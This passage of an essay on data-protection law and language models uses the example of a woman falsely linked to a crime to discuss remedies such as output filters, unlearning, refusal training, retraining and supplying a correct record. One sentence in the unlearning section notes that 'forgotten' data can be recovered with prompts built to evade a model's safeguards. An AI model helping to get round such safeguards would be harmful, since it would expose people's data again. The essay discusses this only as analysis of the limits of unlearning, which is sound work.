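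Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's negotiations have paused because of divisions within its largest group, the EPP. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights group LDH, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, companies and academics urged lawmakers in November not to weaken people's rights. The existing definition of personal data applies unless Parliament and the Council agree on a new text.

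### Remedies when there is no record to correct

Suppose a regulator rules that the false claim about Rui Sample is Ana's personal data and orders the provider to remove it. A search engine would comply with such an order by removing a link. Staufer cites an average of 47,000 requests a month asking Google to remove web addresses from its results, 84% of them from private individuals. Approval rates range from 3.4% to 34.4% for categories such as professional information, and from 48.2% to 96.8% for categories such as home addresses and sexual orientation.

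The quickest remedy for a language model is an output filter, which blocks or rewrites answers and leaves the weights unchanged. In Bernklau's case, Microsoft's Copilot blocked his name entirely. Magnussen and Böhme point out that this kind of block could stop readers and employers from finding a journalist's work. A filter on a name also affects everyone else who has that name.

noyb ran into the same problem in an earlier complaint, from April 2024, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person.

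A narrower filter would have to recognise the false claim in any wording or language, so the provider would probably need to store the claim next to Ana's name. That would create a kind of record that didn't exist before.

Showing that any remedy has worked is also hard. If the provider asks 300 varied questions and the claim never appears, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 500 people a year asked about Ana, five of them might still read the claim.

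Unlearning methods go further and try to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. Staufer's review of this research finds that people can often recover the "forgotten" information with further training or with prompts designed to evade a model's safeguards. It is difficult to confirm that a fact is gone because models store facts in overlapping ways. The methods also need a list of what to forget, and one benchmark he discusses for removing facts about people covers only public figures.

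That list would be hard to write for an invented link. The pages connecting Ana with Rui are accurate conference programmes, and making the model forget them would remove true information to prevent a false claim. If the problem is an inference from her surname, removing the rule behind it would change answers about everyone with that surname.

Magnussen and Böhme expect errors of fact, errors of location and outdated claims to be relatively easy to handle with unlearning, and the other kinds to be harder. This seems optimistic for claims with no basis at all, because they have no source to remove. If a provider suppressed one invented crime, the model might invent another. Unlearning also deletes information without adding the right answer, so it is not enough for rectification.

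Magnussen and Böhme also suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily during training, or teaching models to decline questions about people who aren't famous. But in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training did much less to prevent errors that drew on the person's name than errors unrelated to it. So false links based on real associations may be among the hardest to prevent with refusal training.

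Retraining without the pages about Ana is the surest way to remove what the model learned from them, but it is expensive. Developers regularly train new models, though, and could leave her pages out of the next one. The new model could still infer her nationality from her surname. It might also make more mistakes about her, because its training data would lack the staff page from which the old model learned her employer.

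The most promising approach to rectification may be to give the model a short, correct record whenever someone asks about Ana. When Hu and colleagues put the profiles of two similar scientists in the prompt, models rarely confused the two. But the provider would then have to keep a file on Ana, and she would have to tell the provider what to put in it.
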